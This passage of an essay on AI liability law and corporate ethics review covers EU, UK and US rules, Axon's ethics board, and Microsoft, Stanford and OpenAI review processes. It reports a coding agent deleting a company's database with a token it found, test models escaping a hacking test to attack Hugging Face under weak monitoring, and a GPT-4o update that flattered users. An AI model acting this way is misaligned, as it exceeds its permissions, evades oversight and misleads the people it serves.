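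| A broken hip | Yes | Personal injury |
| A holiday spoiled because a rental booking vanished | No | Purely financial loss or disappointment |

The preamble justifies excluding professional data as a way to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. This reasoning has some merit, since businesses can negotiate contracts, buy insurance and keep backups in a separate location. But PocketOS had little power to negotiate with its suppliers, and coding agents do much of their damage to professional data.

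Hugging Face would do no better, because it is also a company and the model that did most of the attacking was a prototype that OpenAI had never placed on the market. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the European debate over who is responsible when systems cause harm during testing, before commercial release. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove negligence claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir and argues for a new attempt. Without such a law, these companies depend on their contracts and on each country's own law of negligence.

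### Britain's law on self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. A car can count as self-driving only if the government authorises it, which requires a company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, to take responsibility for how the car drives. The scheme's safety principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

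While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a *user-in-charge* and commits no offence if the car runs a red light. The company answers to the regulator, which can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds safety information, commits a crime, and the penalties rise if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under an earlier law, the victim of a crash claims first from the car's insurer, and so does not have to wait while the company and the insurer argue about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

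This law comes closer than the others to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci asked for, because an identifiable party knows in advance that it will have to answer. It also partly protects against the moral crumple zone. The car can signal the user to take over, and the user legally becomes the driver again when the time allowed for this runs out. A startled person who takes over badly could still end up in court, so the protection depends heavily on how much warning the regulator requires.

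Neither Rafaela Vasquez nor George McGee would have benefited from the Act, because both were supposed to be watching the road. The Act shifts responsibility only after a company has said nobody needs to watch the road and has persuaded the government that this is true. It also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it has not been authorised to do so. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

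### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 mostly sets duties that apply before harm occurs. Its strictest general rules concern *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The *provider*, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, must assess and reduce the risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that it records logs and people can oversee it. After release, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

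Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The postponement gives them time to comply, but a person whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects in early 2027 cannot rely on these duties.

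Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, not to victims. The Act can still help a victim indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule is one ground on which a court presumes a defect under the product liability directive. A provider that skipped its risk assessment could therefore be fined and then find it harder to defend an injury claim.

Some of the systems in the earlier cases fall largely outside the high-risk rules. EU vehicle law governs cars, and an ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list. The Act also exempts most pre-release testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend its hacking test to run in such conditions.

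### The US Federal Trade Commission on agents

The United States has no federal law on who must pay when an autonomous system does harm, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, thinks it may not need one yet. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), he argued at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that businesses that use AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes his comparison with ordinary tools: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also objected to describing agents as if they were people, because he thinks companies use such language to avoid liability for outcomes they caused.

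He is right about the language. A company that says its agent "went rogue" shifts attention from its own decisions to the agent's character. But his comparison covers only the easy case, in which the tool does what someone told it to do. Nobody told the agent at PocketOS to delete the database or OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Holding the companies responsible in those cases requires the further argument that they chose to give an unpredictable tool dangerous powers, which is the reply to Matthias based on the decision to release.

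Ferguson had sounded different two years earlier. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He warned that punishing a developer for what others might do with its tool would discourage innovation. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's case concerned possible misuse by customers, while the 2026 incidents involved harm by the companies' own agents. Still, Zweifel-Keegan sees the attack on Hugging Face as a turning point in Washington's attitude to liability. By the end of September, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

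The agency can call a practice unfair only if it shows a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. That test fits a fraud against shoppers better than a break-in at another technology company. The agency can also act against companies that deceive the public. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it could enforce safety commitments like those leading AI developers made at the White House that week, so a voluntary promise may gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly.

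Hacking law is harder to apply to autonomous agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the need to prove intent makes criminal charges against OpenAI unlikely and is also an obstacle to civil claims. Senators from both parties responded by calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

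### Whistleblowers under SB 53

All these rules except the strictest forms of product liability depend heavily on what a company knew, and the people who can reveal this usually work there. SB 53, the California law on reporting AI safety incidents, protects some of them and has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern or use a contract to silence them. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a *catastrophic risk*. The threshold for catastrophic risk is the same number of deaths or amount of damage that kept the attack on Hugging Face outside SB 53's reporting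 rules. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

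Such a channel might have helped the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, and a quarterly report could have brought their warning to the directors. But the law would have protected them only if their jobs included dealing with safety incidents and the danger they described was large enough. A software engineer who came across the agents' message board by chance might not qualify. SB 53 also does not protect anyone for talking to journalists, which is how the public learned of the emails. Other employment laws may protect such people in some cases.

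SB 53 also does not require executives to act on the warnings they receive. It affects liability indirectly, because an executive who has received a documented warning will find it hard to convince a jury that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Liability proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to make such lawsuits easier to win. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would make developers and deployers liable for harm to a business or consumer. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private individuals and federal and state attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Because it includes harm to businesses, it could cover a company like PocketOS, which the EU directive leaves out.

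In October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when the developers' AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act goes further, as part of a much larger scheme of federal testing and safety standards. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published its draft text on 2 December. Its liability clause, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as ambitious, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs referred directly to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara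 Jacobs, 2026).

The word "unintended" makes the lack of intent, which is usually an excuse, part of what makes the developer liable. Hugging Face is clearly a third party because it had no part in OpenAI's test. PocketOS is a less clear case because it had chosen to use the agent, though its car rental customers had not.

The draft is far from becoming law. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would leave stronger state laws in place, probably including AB 316.

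### Arguments over strict liability

The broadest proposal is a model bill for US states written by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm without requiring victims to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. This is stricter than the EU directive, under which a careful company is not liable if its product was not defective.

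Opponents of strict liability worry first about cost. Suppose a company's agents cause $10 million of harm a year, and monitoring that costs $2 million would reduce this to $3 million. Under a negligence rule, a court would probably consider it careless not to monitor, so the company pays for the monitoring and the victims bear the remaining $3 million. Under strict liability, the company pays for the monitoring and the remaining harm, and its prices go up. In this example, the stricter rule changes who pays for the remaining harm but doesn't make the agents any safer.

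Supporters can accept the arithmetic and still say that the company should pay, because it profits from the agents and the victims never agreed to the risk. They can also point out that the example assumes a court knows which precautions were worth taking, when the company knows far more than any judge about how its models behave. A claimant suing OpenAI for negligence, for example, would have to find out that the company had a monitoring tool and argue that not using it in the hacking tests was unreasonable. A company that expects to pay for every serious accident has a reason to switch on such a tool without waiting for a court ruling.

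The objection that liability discourages innovation is harder to answer. A developer that must pay for all the harm its system causes, but receives only part of the benefit, may hold back a system that would have done more good than harm. If an AI model helps researchers find a cheap drug, for example, most of the gain goes to patients. Tesla used a similar argument about safety features. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act says that liability does not stop companies from innovating and merely rewards safer designs. But some useful products will be too expensive to insure even when their makers have taken every sensible precaution. The innovation objection is weaker for a poorly tested agent than for a vaccine or a medical tool, and lawmakers could treat these differently.

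Strict liability could leave the market to the largest companies. They can absorb a $50 million judgment, but a start-up with ten employees would go bankrupt and may not find insurance. Strict liability would also be less effective against start-ups, since a firm with $500,000 in the bank cannot pay more than that, however much harm its agent does. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would solve part of this problem if insurers were willing to offer it.

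The model bill is meant to avoid the problem by covering only developers of the most powerful models, and only catastrophes. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, it would also void contracts that make others reimburse such a developer, so a large developer could not shift the cost to a small company that built a tool on its model. The EU directive is milder. It lets a manufacturer agree not to recover damages from a small firm whose software it uses in a larger product, but the injured person can still claim from either.

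Limiting strict liability to catastrophes answers much of the objection about small developers, but it excludes nearly all the harm that AI agents have done so far. PocketOS would still have to prove that someone was careless or that a product was defective, and Hugging Face probably would too.

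## Axon's ethics board: outside advisers who were overruled

Liability law mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt. Axon, the Arizona company that makes Tasers and is the largest US producer of police body cameras, tried to hear objections earlier by setting up an AI ethics board of paid outside advisers in 2018. The board lasted four years, far longer than Google's advisory council. In 2019 it persuaded Axon to keep face recognition off its cameras. In May 2022 it voted against testing drones armed with Tasers. Axon publicly announced such drones less than three weeks later, and nine of the twelve board members resigned.

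### What the board could see and do

Axon sells to police forces, but its products mostly affect the people whom officers stop, film or shock. The board was supposed to speak up for those people, though it had no power to block anything. Its role was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). One member, Jeremy Gillula, said much the same in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*.

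The board's eleven members in 2019 came from computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. Axon chose the first members and offered each $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Some declined the money or gave it to charity. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited refused to join, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. Before the board began its work, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP wrote to it. The coalition argued that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable, and that an ethics process was legitimate only if it centred on people from heavily policed communities.

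Axon promised the members who did sign that they could discuss any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it, and that it would explain how people might misuse it. The chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings, and the board reported in 2019 that Axon had never failed to provide information it asked for. But in one case, members learned about a product only shortly before the meeting to discuss it. They concluded that they needed to be involved before Axon began designing a product, because changes soon become too expensive. They also urged Axon to write in-house checklists so that its engineers would consider the same questions without the board.

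The confidentiality terms let board members speak publicly about a technology only after Axon had made it public. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it means outsiders cannot tell how many bad ideas the board stopped.

### The advice Axon followed

In its first public recommendation, the board advised Axon not to develop *face matching*, which identifies a person by comparing their face with those in a database. The members found the technology too unreliable on a moving camera in poor light, and worse at recognising women, young people and people of colour. They expected false matches to be especially harmful in policing, because one could lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous.

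Axon agreed on the day the report came out, 27 June 2019. Smith said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. Following the advice did not require much change, since Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. But police forces wanted the feature, and a public refusal made it awkward to reverse the decision quietly. The board members said they would reconsider face matching once the software was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups.

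They later credited themselves with other successes, including Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A person would fly the drone and fire the weapon, so the system was not autonomous, and the board members wanted to keep it that way. Their conditions ruled out even a standing instruction to fire at anyone holding a gun.

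*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the year of discussion that followed. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, had chaired the board. The members chose to judge the idea by its most persuasive use. Police in the United States were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could get close without risking an officer's life.

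The members then designed a pilot with every safeguard they thought it needed. A supervisor would have to confirm that a shot was within the rules before the weapon unlocked. Elected legislators would have to approve the drones first, and Axon would have to be able to disable them if a police force misused them. After setting these conditions, the members voted eight to four against going ahead with the pilot, even if Axon accepted them all.

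The four members thought that the chance to reduce police killings justified a trial in a few cities. The eight doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and many enforce their own rules poorly. Officers fired by one agency often find work at another, and in Florida nearly 1,100 previously fired officers were working in a typical year. The pilot was planned around an ideal police force, but if it succeeded, Axon could sell the drones to much worse ones.

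The evidence on Tasers was inconclusive. A Chicago study found that officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not fire their guns less often, though incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% increase in the use of force, but the Tasers were not assigned at random.

The majority's argument was mostly about the police, so Axon could not have answered it by redesigning the drone. In effect, the majority was asking the company to wait until policing improved, which could take decades, while the shootings continued. A reasonable company might have sided with the four members in the minority. The board's members accepted that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they had insisted on firm controls.

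### The announcement after Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On the night of 31 May, Friedman called an emergency video meeting of the board, according to the press report *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Axon had told the members that it was about to announce Taser drones as a defence against mass shootings. They pleaded with the company to hold back, but it announced the drones on 2 June.

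The plan was very different from the pilot. Axon suggested keeping drones in school ceilings, where a remote operator could launch one during an attack and steer it using the school's cameras. Smith compared the drones to sprinklers, which prevent a catastrophe or limit its effects, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). AI News' *Axon AI ethics board resign taser drone announcement* (2022) reports that he thought the country was stuck in "fruitless debates" after each shooting and needed "new and better solutions".

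Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser's probes, and a drone cannot open a classroom door, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The members had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, which the new plan required. Many of them thought the company was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

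They also accused Axon of breaking its commitment to consult them. Its published principles promised a discussion while it was *considering* a risky technology. Axon could argue that it had launched no product and had told the board a few days before the public announcement, but such a late warning hardly counts as a discussion. This seems to have weighed heavily with the members, since only eight had opposed the pilot and at least one of the nine who resigned must have voted for it.

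Smith said it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". Friedman had already asked why there was any hurry, since even on Axon's own best timeline it would not have a product for a couple of years (both remarks are in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Friedman's point is the better one, because if Axon only wanted "to initiate a conversation", as it said (Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022), it could have waited for the board's report, which the members were just beginning to write and which Axon had agreed to make public.

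### What resigning achieved

Axon overruled the board's vote, but the resignations that followed seem to have led it to pause the project. It helped that the advisers were outsiders with other jobs, who could sign their names and lose no more than a modest fee. The OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests, by contrast, spoke to reporters anonymously.

But the members could resign only once, and doing so ended their access to Axon's plans. Despite the pause, Smith was meeting teachers and policymakers by January 2023 to win support for armed drones, Friedman and colleagues wrote, and the Policing Project (2023) said the company was promoting them at an event that week. Axon later bought a military drone maker, The Markup reported. *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* (Azizi Kashi, August 2026) listed drones among the products Axon sells.

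The members could also publish. Once Axon had announced the drones, the confidentiality agreements no longer stopped the nine from discussing what was public, and in January 2023 they released their safeguards and their reasons, which other companies and legislators can now use. If Axon had quietly kept developing the drones instead, the members would have needed its permission to say anything about them. A right to publish after, say, 60 days would have given the board more influence without letting it veto products, but it might also have made Axon more reluctant to show the board its plans.

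### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon merged what was left of the board with a community panel to form the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, according to TMCnet (2022). Its members include community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. This partly meets the civil rights groups' 2018 request.

The council, however, reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The old board could not examine everything either, but Axon had promised to bring it any new technology that carried substantial ethical risks. Because the number of reviews is limited, it matters a great deal who picks the products.

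Axon has meanwhile moved further into AI. Its Draft One software turns body camera audio into a draft police report within seconds, and police in Oklahoma City were using it by May 2024. Axon's *What does AI mean for the future of public safety* stresses that officers must review, edit and approve every report, and that the company builds AI "never to automate responsibility". This rule makes the officer clearly answerable for a false statement in court. But an officer who has approved a hundred accurate drafts may only skim the next one, much as Uber's test operators were bound to lose vigilance on a familiar route. If that draft is wrong, the officer will take the blame for the software's error, even though Axon designed the software to save officers time.

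Police use of AI to write reports is spreading. Canada's federal police were testing it in two provinces by June 2026, according to CityNews Calgary's *How Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026).

### Face recognition in Edmonton

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) said that the technology had become much more accurate and the rules for overseeing it were clearer. He called the trial early-stage research, not a launch. He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not say what the council had advised.

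About 50 officers wore the cameras. The software compared recorded faces with two watch lists. One had 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and the other had 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Trained staff reviewed any matches later, so officers did not learn of them while on the street. These details come from the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

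Some of this follows the old board's advice. Smith promised to tune the system to avoid false matches even if it then missed people on the list, the trade-off the board had preferred for enforcement. But the members had also wanted the software to work equally well for everyone, and Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still make it less accurate for darker-skinned people. They had discussed a small "most wanted" list, whereas nine in ten people on Edmonton's lists were there because of a police warning flag, not a serious warrant. They had also refused to endorse any system that police could customise completely, yet Axon lets each force draw up its own list.

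Even a rare error matters at this scale. If 50 cameras each record 200 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, it will flag ten innocent people daily. In the trial, a reviewer could discard those matches at the station. Edmonton's police hope the software will eventually alert officers to dangerous people nearby, but officers would then have much less time to check each match.

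Friedman objected that Axon had published no evidence that the technology was now good enough, and that neither a vendor nor a police force should make this decision alone. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection. But Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's risk assessment only on 2 December, the day Axon and the police announced the trial. The police said the law required them to submit the assessment, not to wait for a response.

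Axon would not say whose software it was using. In April 2026 Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier as Corsight AI. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias, but the British Standards Institution has given the company a mark of trust. A fault in the Edmonton system had prevented any matching for a week, and the police had asked for three more weeks. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis. The chair of the police commission disagreed, and said he expected the police to report on the trial before taking further action.

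## Ethics review inside engineering: procedures and evidence of their effect

Axon's ethics board reviewed the company's products from outside and gave its opinion. Other organisations have built ethics review into ordinary engineering steps, such as writing requirements, approving a budget or deciding on a release. These procedures differ in who reviews the work, how early they do it and whether the reviewers can stop a project. Most of the evidence that the procedures work comes from people who run them or have gone through them.

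### IEEE 7000: from a value to a design requirement

IEEE 7000-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, begins ethics review before a system has a design. Under the standard, managers and engineers ask selected stakeholders which values matter to them, rank the answers, and trace each value through to the finished design (IEEE, 2021). *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the underlying method as a single framework for managing innovation, risk and software development.

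Suppose a company plans a home-care robot for an 84-year-old woman who lives alone. The robot will remind her to take her pills, notice if she falls, and connect her to a call centre. The team first describes how the robot will work and whom it will affect, including the woman, her daughter, a visiting nurse and the call centre's staff. Then the team asks them what they care about. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) recommends using ethical theories to help with this. For example, the team might ask what good and harm the robot could do, and then what duties its makers have towards the woman.

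Everyone mentions privacy, but they mean different things by it. The woman doesn't want strangers to see her undressed, or her daughter to know when she goes to bed. The nurse doesn't want the robot to film her at work. Privacy also conflicts with safety, because the robot is most useful if it can see a fall in the bathroom. The group might agree that safety comes first once the woman has fallen, and privacy the rest of the time. The team can then write ethical requirements and turn each into a design requirement that an engineer can build and test.

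| What privacy means | Ethical requirement | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers don't see her undressed | Nobody sees pictures from the bathroom or bedroom unless she has fallen | A cover closes over the camera in those rooms, and a depth sensor that records only outlines detects falls |
| Her daughter doesn't follow her every move | Her daughter learns of falls and missed pills, and of nothing else without her consent | The daughter's app has no live picture, and only the woman can switch on further reports |
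| Visitors know when the robot is filming | A visitor can see that the camera is on and turn it off | A light shows when the camera is recording, and a button on the robot closes the cover |

The team also looks for ways the design could still fail. If the sensor mistakes a dropped towel for a fall once a week, the cover will open for a stranger about 50 times a year, often while the woman is undressed. So the team requires the robot to first ask her aloud whether she is all right, and to open the cover only if she doesn't answer within 20 seconds. The team records which value each requirement serves, so that an engineer who later wants to replace the depth sensor with a cheaper second camera can see why the robot has a depth sensor.

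The company's own managers and engineers carry out the review. Nobody from outside has to approve the project, and only the managers can stop the work. The company also selects the stakeholders, so if it consults only enthusiastic customers, it will hear mostly about convenience. The standard doesn't help much with the technical side either, so a team could follow every step and still build a bad fall detector. According to *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022), the edition adopted by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as privacy.

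In Compliance Magazine's *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process* illustrates the need for the standard with a hospital patient named Quintana, whose room a robotic device entered in place of a doctor. The article suggests that a geofence could have alerted his family beforehand, so they could ask the hospital to use the device only for minor news. This is easy to think of afterwards, but the standard relies on the hope that a relative would have mentioned it if asked before the hospital bought the device.

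Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* mentions four case studies that tested the method, one of them with a telemedicine start-up, but the people who developed the method also ran the studies. Such studies can show that a company is able to follow the steps and that the steps identify values nobody had thought of. To show that patients are better off, researchers would have to compare the product with a similar one designed in the usual way.

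### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft reserves its closest review for *sensitive uses*. A product team has to report a project as a sensitive use if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify because it could affect their life opportunities, and the home-care robot would qualify because it could seriously injure someone.

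Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team, part of its Office of Responsible AI, then examines the project and advises the developers on how to reduce the risk. The review can end with conditions on the product or with a refusal. Microsoft says it has declined to build or deploy some AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

Microsoft restricts access to Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice from recordings. The product could help someone who is losing the ability to speak, but it could also help a fraudster impersonate someone in a call to their bank. Customers must apply and explain their intended use, and the person whose voice is copied must record a statement of consent. These conditions make misuse harder while keeping the product available to those who need it, but they do not stop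 competitors from selling voice cloning to anyone.

In its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft says its Office of Responsible AI defines and updates a separate category of restricted uses, which carry specific limits on development or deployment. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment of its most capable models if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, but the company itself decides whether a risk meets that description.

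Microsoft's review has grown since it began. The company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls it the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program. In 2024, pre-deployment reviews covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Microsoft's own Phi models, according to the company's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). A central process now checks before release that teams have dealt with the risks they found.

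*Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in September that the company had rewritten the internal standard behind these reviews. According to IT Brief UK, Microsoft now thinks that AI agents need continuous oversight because their risks change as they interact with users and other systems. It is putting more emphasis on giving each agent an identity, limiting the tools it can use and monitoring its actions. This is sensible, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and no reviewer could have found that file before the agent's release.

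There is less evidence about the review's effects. Microsoft publishes case studies of teams that went through its governance process, including one that took a memory feature through the sensitive uses review and one that released a small model able to operate a computer. But the company chose these cases, and they end with a product that people can use, so outsiders can't learn from them how reviewers treat projects that should not go ahead, or how often reviewers see such projects.

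### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University ties its ethics and society review to research funding. American universities already have institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects. According to Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Debra Satz remarked in an email about a rejected grant proposal that these boards considered risks to human subjects but ignored risks to society. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein got the idea for the new review from her remark.

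It applies to grants from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

1. Researchers who apply for a grant write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also commit to ways of reducing those risks.
2. A panel of faculty members from different disciplines reads the statement and responds, and the researchers revise it with the panel's help.
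3. The researchers receive the money only when they have completed this process.

The panel therefore meets the researchers before the work starts, and it can hold up their grant. This gives it more power than Axon's board had, although researchers who find money elsewhere can go ahead without its approval. It also has an advantage over reviewers inside a company, because its professors don't lose sales when a project is delayed.

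In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, failure to involve a wide enough range of people in the research, *dual use* (the chance that someone will use the results to cause harm), and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, all the researchers were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project.

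These results are encouraging, but the sample was small. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the first figure, which is consistent with 15 of 26 people saying yes. The figure is also self-reported. Researchers who expect to apply for another grant have some reason to speak well of the panel, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new research plan to an extra paragraph about data. But 42% did not say that the panel had influenced them, so respondents cannot all have been trying to please it.

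In a November 2024 submission to the National Science Foundation, *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Stanford HAI, 2024), Stanford scholars described five years of running the review. They still recommended this kind of ethical reflection, though they had changed the process since 2020 and found it difficult to administer. Researchers and panel members kept it going for five years, which suggests that they found it bearable and probably useful, but doesn't show that any project did less harm.

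### OpenAI's release of a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode the doubts of some of its testers and released an update to GPT-4o. The update flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began the release on 24 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and started to withdraw the update the next day.

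OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company reviewed updates before release. Each update had to go through four kinds of check.

- Automated tests measured the model's skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as its personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model and judged how it behaved. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks".
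- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, though it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.
- A small number of users tried the new model in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none specifically reported flattery. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to rely on the automated and A/B tests over the expert testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

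The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the model more agreeable, and then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on such a test. Only the testers judged the update independently of whether it pleased users.

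Delaying the update would have done little harm. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users would hardly have missed it for a fortnight while the testers worked out what felt "slightly off". That description was not much to go on, and a company that held back every update because someone felt uneasy would rarely release anything. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days. But its published description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged flattery, and OpenAI had not tested whether its models followed that guidance.

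OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was based on impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for flattery, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes made testers' impressions grounds for stopping a release, which they had not been before. How well the new rule worked is less clear. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its researchers' concerns, but earlier that year executives had reportedly put release dates ahead of employees' warnings.

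### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its own account of the GPT-4o decision, and nobody outside the company could check it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies remedy this by letting outside evaluators work in their offices with access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

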